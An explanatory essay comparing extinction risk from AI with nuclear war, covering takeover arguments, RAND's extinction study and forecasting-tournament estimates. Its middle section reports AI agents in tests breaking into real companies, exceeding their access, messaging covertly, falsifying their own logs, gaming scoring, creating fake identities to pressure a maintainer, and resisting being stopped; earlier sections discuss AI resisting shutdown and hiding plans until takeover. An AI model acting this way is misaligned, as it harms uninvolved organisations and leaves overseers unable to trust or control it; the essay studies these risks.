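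The one-sentence demand of 2025 mentions neither extinction nor nuclear war, although The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that its signatories warned of humanity's potential extinction. The 2026 letter also mentions neither, but some of its signatories still want something close to arms control. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, for example, wrote that countries should start building the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination" now, even if they never have to use it.

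## Whether an AI could kill everyone

The public statements warn of extinction or loss of control without explaining how either would happen, and later warnings have been just as brief. In *How AI Could Kill Us All*, Klare (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon said AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone before the decade ends. Carlsmith (2021), then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a much fuller argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

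### The argument for a takeover

Carlsmith argues that humans control their surroundings far more than any other species does, mainly because they can plan, learn, communicate and cooperate. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Computers don't have these limits, so AI systems could eventually do all these things much better than people. His *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* likens building such systems to building "a second advanced species".

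Some writers argue that the fate of chimpanzees depends on humans because humans are more intelligent, and that people should therefore be wary of building anything more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but not conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

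But shaping them is difficult. Nobody can write down human values precisely, so developers reward a system for something measurable that usually accompanies what they want. The philosopher David Thorstad collects examples of this going wrong, though he is sceptical of the wider argument (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). One simulated agent was rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Even a well-chosen reward can teach the wrong goal. Another agent learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys themselves, so where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

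Agents with very different goals have a reason to seek money, computing capacity and influence, because these are useful for almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Staying switched on is also useful, because a system will usually achieve less of its goal if someone shuts it down or gives it a different one. A capable system would therefore have a reason to resist correction, and to hide its resistance while its operators could still stop it. Carlsmith thinks such a system might behave well long after its release, until seizing power became less risky. It could do all this without hating anyone, simply by choosing actions that it predicts will achieve its goal.

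Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI system, which would work against people trying to stop it, with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the effort. This difference matters more for extinction than for mass death, because an AI system with a reason to kill the survivors could keep searching for them and change its methods when they hid, which a bomb that has already exploded cannot do. Threats of retaliation might not deter the system, since it could keep copies of itself in many places.

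### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how to gain power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
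| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion worth | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

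The probability that all six are true is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

This gave Carlsmith an estimate of about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Progress in AI could account for most of this increase. Someone now certain that such systems will be feasible and that companies will have strong reasons to build them would multiply only the other four probabilities, which gives 9.9%.

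The 5% is his estimate for existential catastrophe, which can leave survivors, such as people who live on without any say in humanity's future. On his numbers, the chance of extinction by this route is therefore at most 5%, and could be much lower.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, estimated 3% from the same premises and later thought 4% was closer. His figures were lower than Carlsmith's 5% mainly because he was more optimistic about remedies (Alignment Newsletter). A comment on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed far too confident. But 35 of those 95 percentage points are the chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070.

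*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a better objection, that breaking the risk into steps towards catastrophe may bias the estimate downward. One could instead list the steps towards a world where catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Someone who gives each of six steps an 80% chance gets a 26% chance that all six happen. That makes the risk 26% if the steps lead to catastrophe, but 74% if they lead to safety. A perfectly consistent forecaster would get the same answer from either list, but most people are not that consistent, and Carlsmith's choice of steps probably lowers their estimates.

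His 40% probability of a complete loss of power leaves a considerable chance that people would recover from earlier failures. He can imagine people containing the damage after AI systems steal money or seize infrastructure, then passing laws or recalling products. He bases this partly on nuclear history, in which accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and nuclear weapons spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. Correction might fail if AI improved too quickly for anyone to learn from mistakes, or if safer systems cost more and performed worse. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) fear that competition between the United States and China would encourage both to neglect safety.

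### Seeking some power and seeking all of it

Thorstad's main objection is that power can be useful to an agent without the agent seeking it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might likewise have several goals that restrain one another. The argument leads to catastrophe only if a system cares so little about people, or so much about something else, that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to achieve its goals.

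He similarly argues that a misaligned system could be harmless, for example if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The agents with the bucket and the keys were very simple, and he expects training on a wider range of situations to make such errors rarer and smaller. As an informal test, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

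That answer is weak evidence. It indicates that the model can recognise an atrocity, but a system planning a takeover would have every reason to give the same answer, since, as Thorstad himself notes, it would gain nothing by revealing its plan. His broader point is stronger, because the mathematical results do not fill the gap he identifies. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. Shutdown removes those options, so the result somewhat supports the idea that AI systems would resist it. But keeping options open is very different from conquering the world, and the goals that training produces are not a random sample of all possible goals.

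Klare writes that a superintelligent AI will owe "zero loyalty to its human creators", as if nobody disputed it. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown this. But Carlsmith's argument requires only that some of the systems in use seek power on a catastrophic scale, so safeguards are needed even if most systems never would.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every human being will almost certainly die. Their claim does not cover how likely anyone is to build one.

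They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training rewards good behaviour, but nobody chooses or can read the goals that produce it. They compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweet food because it was rich in energy. People now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that have no calories. Similarly, they argue, a superintelligence would have strange goals only loosely related to its training, and few of the ways to satisfy them would involve keeping people alive. It might kill people to prevent interference, or by using the resources they depend on.

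Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what method an AI would use to kill everyone. Someone who plays a much stronger chess program can't predict its moves but can still predict that it will win. The analogy works only if the starting positions are reasonably equal, since even an excellent program loses if it begins without most of its pieces. An AI that started in a company's data centre, with people controlling the electricity, would begin at a serious disadvantage. Carlsmith similarly notes that governments and companies would be watching, and that factories and laboratories take time to build and are hard to hide.

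Reviewers have also questioned the analogy with evolution. The philosopher William MacAskill argued that developers, unlike evolution, can test a system during training and deliberately select for the behaviour they want. He also thought the book too readily concluded that imperfect alignment would lead to catastrophe. Clara Collier, reviewing it in the magazine *Asterisk*, thought the argument depended on the assumption that AI's abilities would leap suddenly, which the book did too little to support. If progress is gradual, people can learn from weaker systems that fail in less harmful ways.

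Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no test on a weaker system can fully reproduce the moment when a system first becomes able to take over. That is true, but the gap between the last test and that moment could be narrow, and the case for near-certain death requires it to be wide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous development instead of relying on such tests.

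Some evidence suggests that the wider dispute also depends on how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down 209 conclusions about existential risk that guests gave on the Lex Fridman podcast. Most of the disagreement came from forecasts and beliefs about causes. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy agree that extinction is unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how quickly its abilities will grow and whether a failure would be recoverable. The sample covers one podcast, and the method captures only what the guests said.

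LeCun expects advances to spread through the industry quickly enough that no single system gains a lasting advantage and defences have time to catch up. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His view depends on the defensive AI systems being reliable. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug. Axios reports that he puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. His argument supports the claim that nobody can guarantee permanent safety from AI, which is also true of nuclear weapons, but it does not show that disaster is almost certain.

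### RAND's three routes

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The paper examines whether an AI could physically succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and does not count a collapse with survivors as extinction. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed.

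The team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion on each.

| Route | RAND's verdict |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way for an AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Unable to determine whether extinction was likely, and unable to rule it out |
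| Climate-altering gases | A true extinction threat, but unclear how AI would help bring it about |

Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A pandemic would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, the threshold in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would then have to find another way to kill them. This obstacle is the main reason the team left the question open.

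The team concluded that faster warming from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But much more powerful greenhouse gases could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". To do it, however, an AI would have to organise production of the gases on an industrial scale and evade international monitoring.

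These results are less reassuring than Vermeer's summary that it would be "very hard" for AI to kill everyone. Only the nuclear finding clearly supports the original hypothesis. One convincing scenario would refute it. It would remain unproven even if all three scenarios had failed, because there may be routes the team did not consider. The report also accepts that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

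RAND concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction:

- It would have to adopt human extinction as an objective.
- It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and conceal what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
- It would have to keep operating after the people who maintain it were dead.

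Keeping itself running may be the hardest of the four capabilities for a system like today's, because power stations and data centres depend on human workers. If the AI killed those workers too early, it would probably shut down before it could kill the last survivors. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems could not cause a loss of control. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, but he opposes halting AI development.

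It is more debatable whether an AI would have to aim for extinction. RAND's three routes suggest it would, since each would take deliberate effort. But people have driven many species to extinction without intending to, and in the takeover argument, people might similarly die because they were in the way or because an AI took the land, water or energy they needed.

### Why every warhead would probably leave survivors

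RAND considered an extreme nuclear scenario in which an AI somehow launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. This overstates the usable arsenal, because about 2,400 of those warheads are retired.

The team judged that people are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone. A rough calculation supports this. A 300-kiloton warhead's blast would flatten typical houses across about 69 square kilometres. If all 12,187 warheads had that yield and their blast areas didn't overlap, they would cover about 840,000 square kilometres, or roughly 0.6% of the world's land. The share of people inside those areas could be far higher, because so many live in cities, but billions live elsewhere.

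Fallout would reach further than the blast, but RAND found that there are not enough warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. RAND also considered soot, and found that even if the weapons exploded over the places with the most to burn, they would put less material into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The meteor comparison is the weakest of these points, since a smaller disaster might still kill every human. The famine estimates provide better support, since even the worst case left about 1.4 billion people with food after two years. An attack with every warhead might produce more soot than that case assumed, but the extra soot would add less and less cooling.

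RAND's conclusion therefore seems sound for the weapons themselves. It would not necessarily hold if an AI could continue attacking the survivors afterwards.

### What an AI in control could do later

The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies threats to human survival, replied that RAND had asked how an AI could kill everyone before asking how it could take control. It argued that conquerors rarely need to kill the whole population. The Netherlands, with a population of about nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam.

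The Observatory argued that once an AI had secure control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, so it would not need a single weapon capable of killing everyone at once. The AI might also hire people, or deceive them, to do work that RAND thought would require capable robots. The Observatory also objected that three human researchers could not expect to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves.

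The reply shows a limit in RAND's test, whose arithmetic about warheads and lethality does not apply to a slow extinction. An AI that controlled the world could wait until machines were able to run its power stations before killing the people who had been running them. Survivors in remote places would offer little protection against extinction if the AI could spend decades finding them.

The reply is much weaker on how an AI would gain control. Germany already had troops in the Netherlands when it bombed Rotterdam, and they could occupy the country after it surrendered. An AI would need people or machines to enforce its orders. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries were still fighting Germany. A worldwide takeover would leave no outside power to liberate anyone, but the AI would first have to overcome every government, including nine with nuclear weapons. Saying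 that an AI would be more intelligent than humans doesn't explain how it would do this.

Control might also pass to AI without any such confrontation. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes how people could gradually come to choose only among options that AI had shaped. He warns that "there might not be some clear, dramatic moment" when they lose their agency. People who had given up control this way would be less able to resist an AI that later endangered them. But the AI would still need some reason to endanger them, and it would have one less reason to kill them if they no longer posed a threat to it.

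RAND has made a good case that killing everyone quickly would be extremely difficult, and that the world's nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to do it. The Observatory has shown that this difficulty would offer little protection after a lasting loss of control over AI. Neither has estimated how likely such a loss is. That depends mainly on whether capable systems will seek power in ways their developers did not intend, and whether people can correct them when they do. Researchers can look for early evidence on both questions in existing systems.

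## What AI systems have done so far

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a long series of actions on a computer, such as writing and running programs. Neither company reported any injuries. The break-in is the closest AI equivalent to Hiroshima, but only in the sense that people arguing about what AI systems might do against their developers' wishes can now point to something AI systems have done.

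### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI meant each agent in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents set up a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the totals are approximate.

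Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They had already worked out the answers, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would reject an answer obtained by cheating. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never installed the check that the agents were trying to get around, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

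The agents obtained far more access than their goal required. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data, and collected passwords and other credentials. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access that might help the group. This resembles the takeover argument's claim that power is useful for almost any goal, although the goal here was only a test score.

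Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but had to rebuild the affected servers and replace credentials. According to Fortune (2026), one Hugging Face employee concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

According to Dubach's account of the attack, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Their activity had already fallen because many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, by which time the agents had turned back to its own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI then began stopping the test runs, and later isolated the main model's weights and delayed other training.

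People regained control with ordinary security measures, but the first to act was a company that had not agreed to take part in the test and did not know whose agents were attacking it. OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other. In early July, its security staff repaired the affected system without realising what the messages meant, and the agents had a new message board within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

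The agents also looked for ways to falsify the logs of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked contained some falsification, all of it minor. Anyone who plans to control AI systems by reading their logs therefore faces the risk that the logs may be inaccurate.

### Break-ins by other companies' models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into a total of three real organisations in six of 141,006 runs. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the contractor running the tests.

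| Model | What it reached | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | No reported intervention; the model continued after identifying the company as real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its malicious software, including one at a security company, whose stolen credentials it then used | A public software registry automatically removed the package, which had been online for about an hour |
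| An internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | The model stopped after identifying the company as real |

The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. Neither of the two victims Anthropic was able to contact had noticed anything.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had good reason to treat the targets as part of an exercise. This is fair for much of what happened, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued in all four of its runs after identifying the company as real in its reasoning. Anthropic is also judging its own product, though it has arranged for METR to review the evidence.

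The extent of the damage is still unclear. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Opus 4.7 deleted records as well as copying them. Anthropic did not mention the deletion in its July account. The article also describes a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

Google and Meta had similar incidents. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and Meta's Muse model broke into another company during a test. Because four developers have had such incidents, one firm's carelessness does not fully explain them.

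### Incidents reported since October

By mid-October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public page. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that the company found or disclosed them months later. In one, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it, describing the money in its reasoning as "effectively abandoned".

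The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers two disclosures by Anthropic. In the first, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which was marked as spam. In the second, more worrying case, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malware during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic said it had great trouble getting the model to give up the attack, even after telling it that real people were involved, but that newer models are less likely to do this.

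On 20 October about 40 AI agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, looking for administrators' passwords and other confidential material. Trajectory Labs, which ran the agents, had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found the real one again. This account comes from the Russian website AndreyEx, whose article *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* summarises reporting by BleepingComputer, so the details need confirmation.

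The incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November was milder. An agent wrote programs to copy outgoing email secretly to an outsider, but never ran them. Anthropic then announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive said that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

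### Deaths linked to AI

The developers' published accounts of these incidents describe no deaths or injuries. People have died in other cases involving AI, though it is harder to establish that AI caused their deaths.

Tech Against Terrorism, a group that studies extremists' use of technology, lists more than 30 cases in which it believes people used AI to prepare or carry out violence. It links them to more than 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026). A British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport discussed the list. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that one entry is a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, before which an engineer used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. Nobody knows how many of the attacks would have failed, or killed fewer people, without AI.

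In the deadliest school shooting on the list, the main complaint against OpenAI is that it failed to pass on a warning. The company suspended the attacker's account in June 2025 over repeated questions about gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) counts 30 suits over that shooting. No court has yet decided whether the company was responsible.

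Military use of AI may account for more deaths. Matthew Petti, in Reason's *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026), points to militaries that rely on AI software for surveillance and targeting. In those cases people had already decided to kill, and might have found their targets without it.

Even if AI were wholly responsible for all 70 deaths on the Tech Against Terrorism list, the total would be about a thousandth of the lowest estimate for Hiroshima. A global catastrophe would kill more than 11 million times as many people as those 70. Software used in war could raise AI's death toll considerably, but an army that uses AI to choose targets still kills with conventional weapons.

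### A trial in a biology laboratory

Many people who worry about malicious use think AI might help someone make a pathogen. The best direct test is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave some of their 153 novice participants access to language models, while the others could use only the internet. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

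With groups of about equal size, that is roughly four people against five, so a single success or failure would have changed the result noticeably. The usual formula for a 95% interval on the difference between two proportions is:

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

The formula puts AI's effect on the completion rate at −1.4 percentage points, plus or minus about 7.5. It is rough when so few people succeed, but it shows that AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate, to about 13%, without the trial detecting it. The group with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

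The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, and it provides no evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that novices lack. A biologist might need AI only for one difficult step in the design.

### The developers' own danger levels

AI companies publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed them. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that, in biology, Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

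OpenAI first treated a newly launched model as a "High" cybersecurity risk in February 2026, as a precaution. About seven months later, in September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the higher "Critical" level.

A company has a commercial reason to rate its model as safe, since a high risk rating can restrict sales. It may also gain publicity from a model that sounds powerful. Outsiders therefore can't treat the company's rating as an independent measurement, though neither motive proves that the rating is wrong.

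The ratings were also a poor guide to which models would cause trouble. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, so it had not rated the models responsible as Critical. Anthropic's models broke into their victims' systems using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. The thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, but these incidents depended at least as much on models acting without permission.

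### Are the incidents getting worse?

Published counts of AI agent incidents are difficult to compare. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, the agents both exceeded their task and engaged in some deception. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, which sells protection against such incidents, had counted 59 by 30 October, with a median of 70 days between the first action and the disclosure. Axios's *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These totals probably differ because each group counts something different, from thoroughly documented cases to unexamined alerts.

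The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up 8% from the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The rise is small, and it came just after the Hugging Face attack had prompted people to look for such incidents.

OpenAI has better evidence that the problem can grow with training. When it re-examined a training run that contributed to the main Hugging Face model, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common as training went on. The training had rewarded some of this cheating. A company that can detect the behaviour could in principle stop rewarding it, but OpenAI improved its detection only after learning from the attack what to look for.

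Anthropic's three incidents suggest the opposite, since only the newest model stopped. Anthropic is rightly cautious about this, because the models faced different situations. Anonymous employees of Anthropic and OpenAI describe more worrying behaviour in models that the public has not seen, though outsiders cannot check their claims. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some internal models hid their reasoning and that testers sometimes could not control them.

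### Minor mishaps or a warning

AI Central's blog post *Profitable Panic* argues that each incident looks less serious when examined individually. The false police tip went to a spam folder, and the unauthorised edits that OpenAI's agents made on Wikimedia's sites changed nothing the public could see. The post compares news about AI to news about plane crashes, which leaves out the flights that landed safely. It also suggests that the companies profit from the alarm.

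The comparison with flights is useful because the failure rate is low. Anthropic's six bad runs amount to about one in every 23,500. But software runs so often that even rare failures become routine, and at that rate a million similar tests would produce more than 40 break-ins. The rate among ordinary users should be lower, because Anthropic's tests lacked some of the safeguards on its public products.

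OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the independent investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last warning people get. The computer scientist Stuart Russell stresses that loss of control has happened only in cyberspace "so far", and thinks it could easily happen in financial markets. A market crash would be serious, but far less so than mass death.

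The falsified logs and fake identities are some evidence of one of RAND's four requirements for extinction, the ability to conceal and persuade. But in none of these incidents did an agent aim to kill people or take control of weapons or factories, and all the agents depended on computers that people maintained. The incidents show that AI agents have taken unsanctioned action, but not that they have the physical means of mass killing.

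A few years without a catastrophe can rule out only very high levels of risk. About four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 66% if the annual risk is a constant 10%, and 99.6% if it is a constant 1 in 1,000. Someone who thought these two risk levels equally likely beforehand should now favour the lower one by only about three to two.

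The record for nuclear war is longer. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the annual risk had been 5% throughout, the chance of such a long gap would have been less than 2%. With an annual risk of 1%, it would have been 44%, so even this record is consistent with a substantial danger.

The calculation also assumes constant risk, a poor assumption for AI because developers keep replacing the systems. Four safe years with weaker models provide little evidence about a model that could plan for months or operate machinery without people. An agent that kept running on outside computers after its developer tried to shut it down would be more informative. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself out of the company's systems in the three incidents it disclosed in July.

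## Both risks on one scale in a forecasting tournament and a Lancet Commission

Neither track record can give a probability of catastrophe, so any estimate must rely on people's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked a large group of people about both risks, using the same questions, dates and thresholds for each. A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* was still using the answers in October 2026.

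### How the tournament worked

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI and about a dozen in nuclear weapons. The rest studied biology, climate or long-run risks in general. According to Bridget Williams of the institute, participants first made forecasts alone and later joined teams. Each team gave the strongest argument for its median forecast, along with plausible arguments for higher and lower ones. Superforecasters and experts started in separate teams, then worked in mixed ones, and could change their forecasts after hearing the other side.

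For questions about dates after 2030, the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which each person also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored highest. Forecasting contests normally reward accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, and nobody would be alive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' answers also make accurate short-range forecasts. Nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts about the end of the century.

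A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives each group's median forecasts. The AI forecasts come from Hadshar, and the nuclear forecasts come from the institute's post on nuclear risk. "Experts" means AI experts in the AI rows and nuclear experts in the nuclear rows.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
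|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | Experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | Experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
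| Nuclear extinction | Experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |

Which risk looks greater depends on the date and on whether the threshold is catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030. For the period to 2100, they still thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The experts thought AI was the more likely cause of both catastrophe and extinction by 2100.

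Only 13 nuclear experts answered, and people who study a danger may overrate it. But 45 experts from other fields also gave a median of 8% for nuclear catastrophe, so the nuclear experts don't seem to have inflated that figure. For nuclear extinction, the other experts' median was 0.19%, about a third of the nuclear experts' median.

### Expected deaths

Converting these forecasts into expected deaths takes one more number, the share of humanity *d* that dies in a catastrophe short of extinction:

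*expected deaths = 8 billion × [P(extinction) + d × (P(catastrophe) − P(extinction))]*

The tournament's threshold means that *d* is at least 10%. With *d* at exactly 10%, the superforecasters' AI figures give:

8 billion × [0.0038 + 0.1 × (0.0213 − 0.0038)] ≈ 44 million

| Forecasts used | Expected deaths by 2100 if *d* = 10% | If *d* = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 44 million | 86 million |
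| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 37 million | 132 million |
| AI, experts | 312 million | 528 million |
| Nuclear war, experts | 104 million | 282 million |

On the superforecasters' numbers, the order reverses when *d* passes about 14%. Another of their answers suggests that *d* would be well above that. Williams reports that both groups saw a chance of around 6% that world production of the main crops would fall by at least 70% within three years by 2100, and most teams that discussed the causes thought nuclear war the most likely. In the 2022 famine study, a smaller fall of about 50% left 37% of people without food. The answers aren't fully consistent, since 6% is more than the 4% that superforecasters gave to any nuclear catastrophe. Still, the superforecasters seem to have had very severe famines in mind, so on their forecasts nuclear war probably has the higher expected deaths.

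The experts' figures make a stronger case that AI is the greater risk. Even if AI catastrophes short of extinction killed only 10% of people and nuclear ones killed 40%, AI would still account for slightly more expected deaths, 312 million compared with 282 million.

The calculation leaves out anything below the threshold, such as a nuclear war that killed 300 million people. This omission probably lowers the nuclear total more than the AI one. The calculation also uses median forecasts, but expected deaths depend on the average forecast, which a few very high forecasts can raise far above the median.

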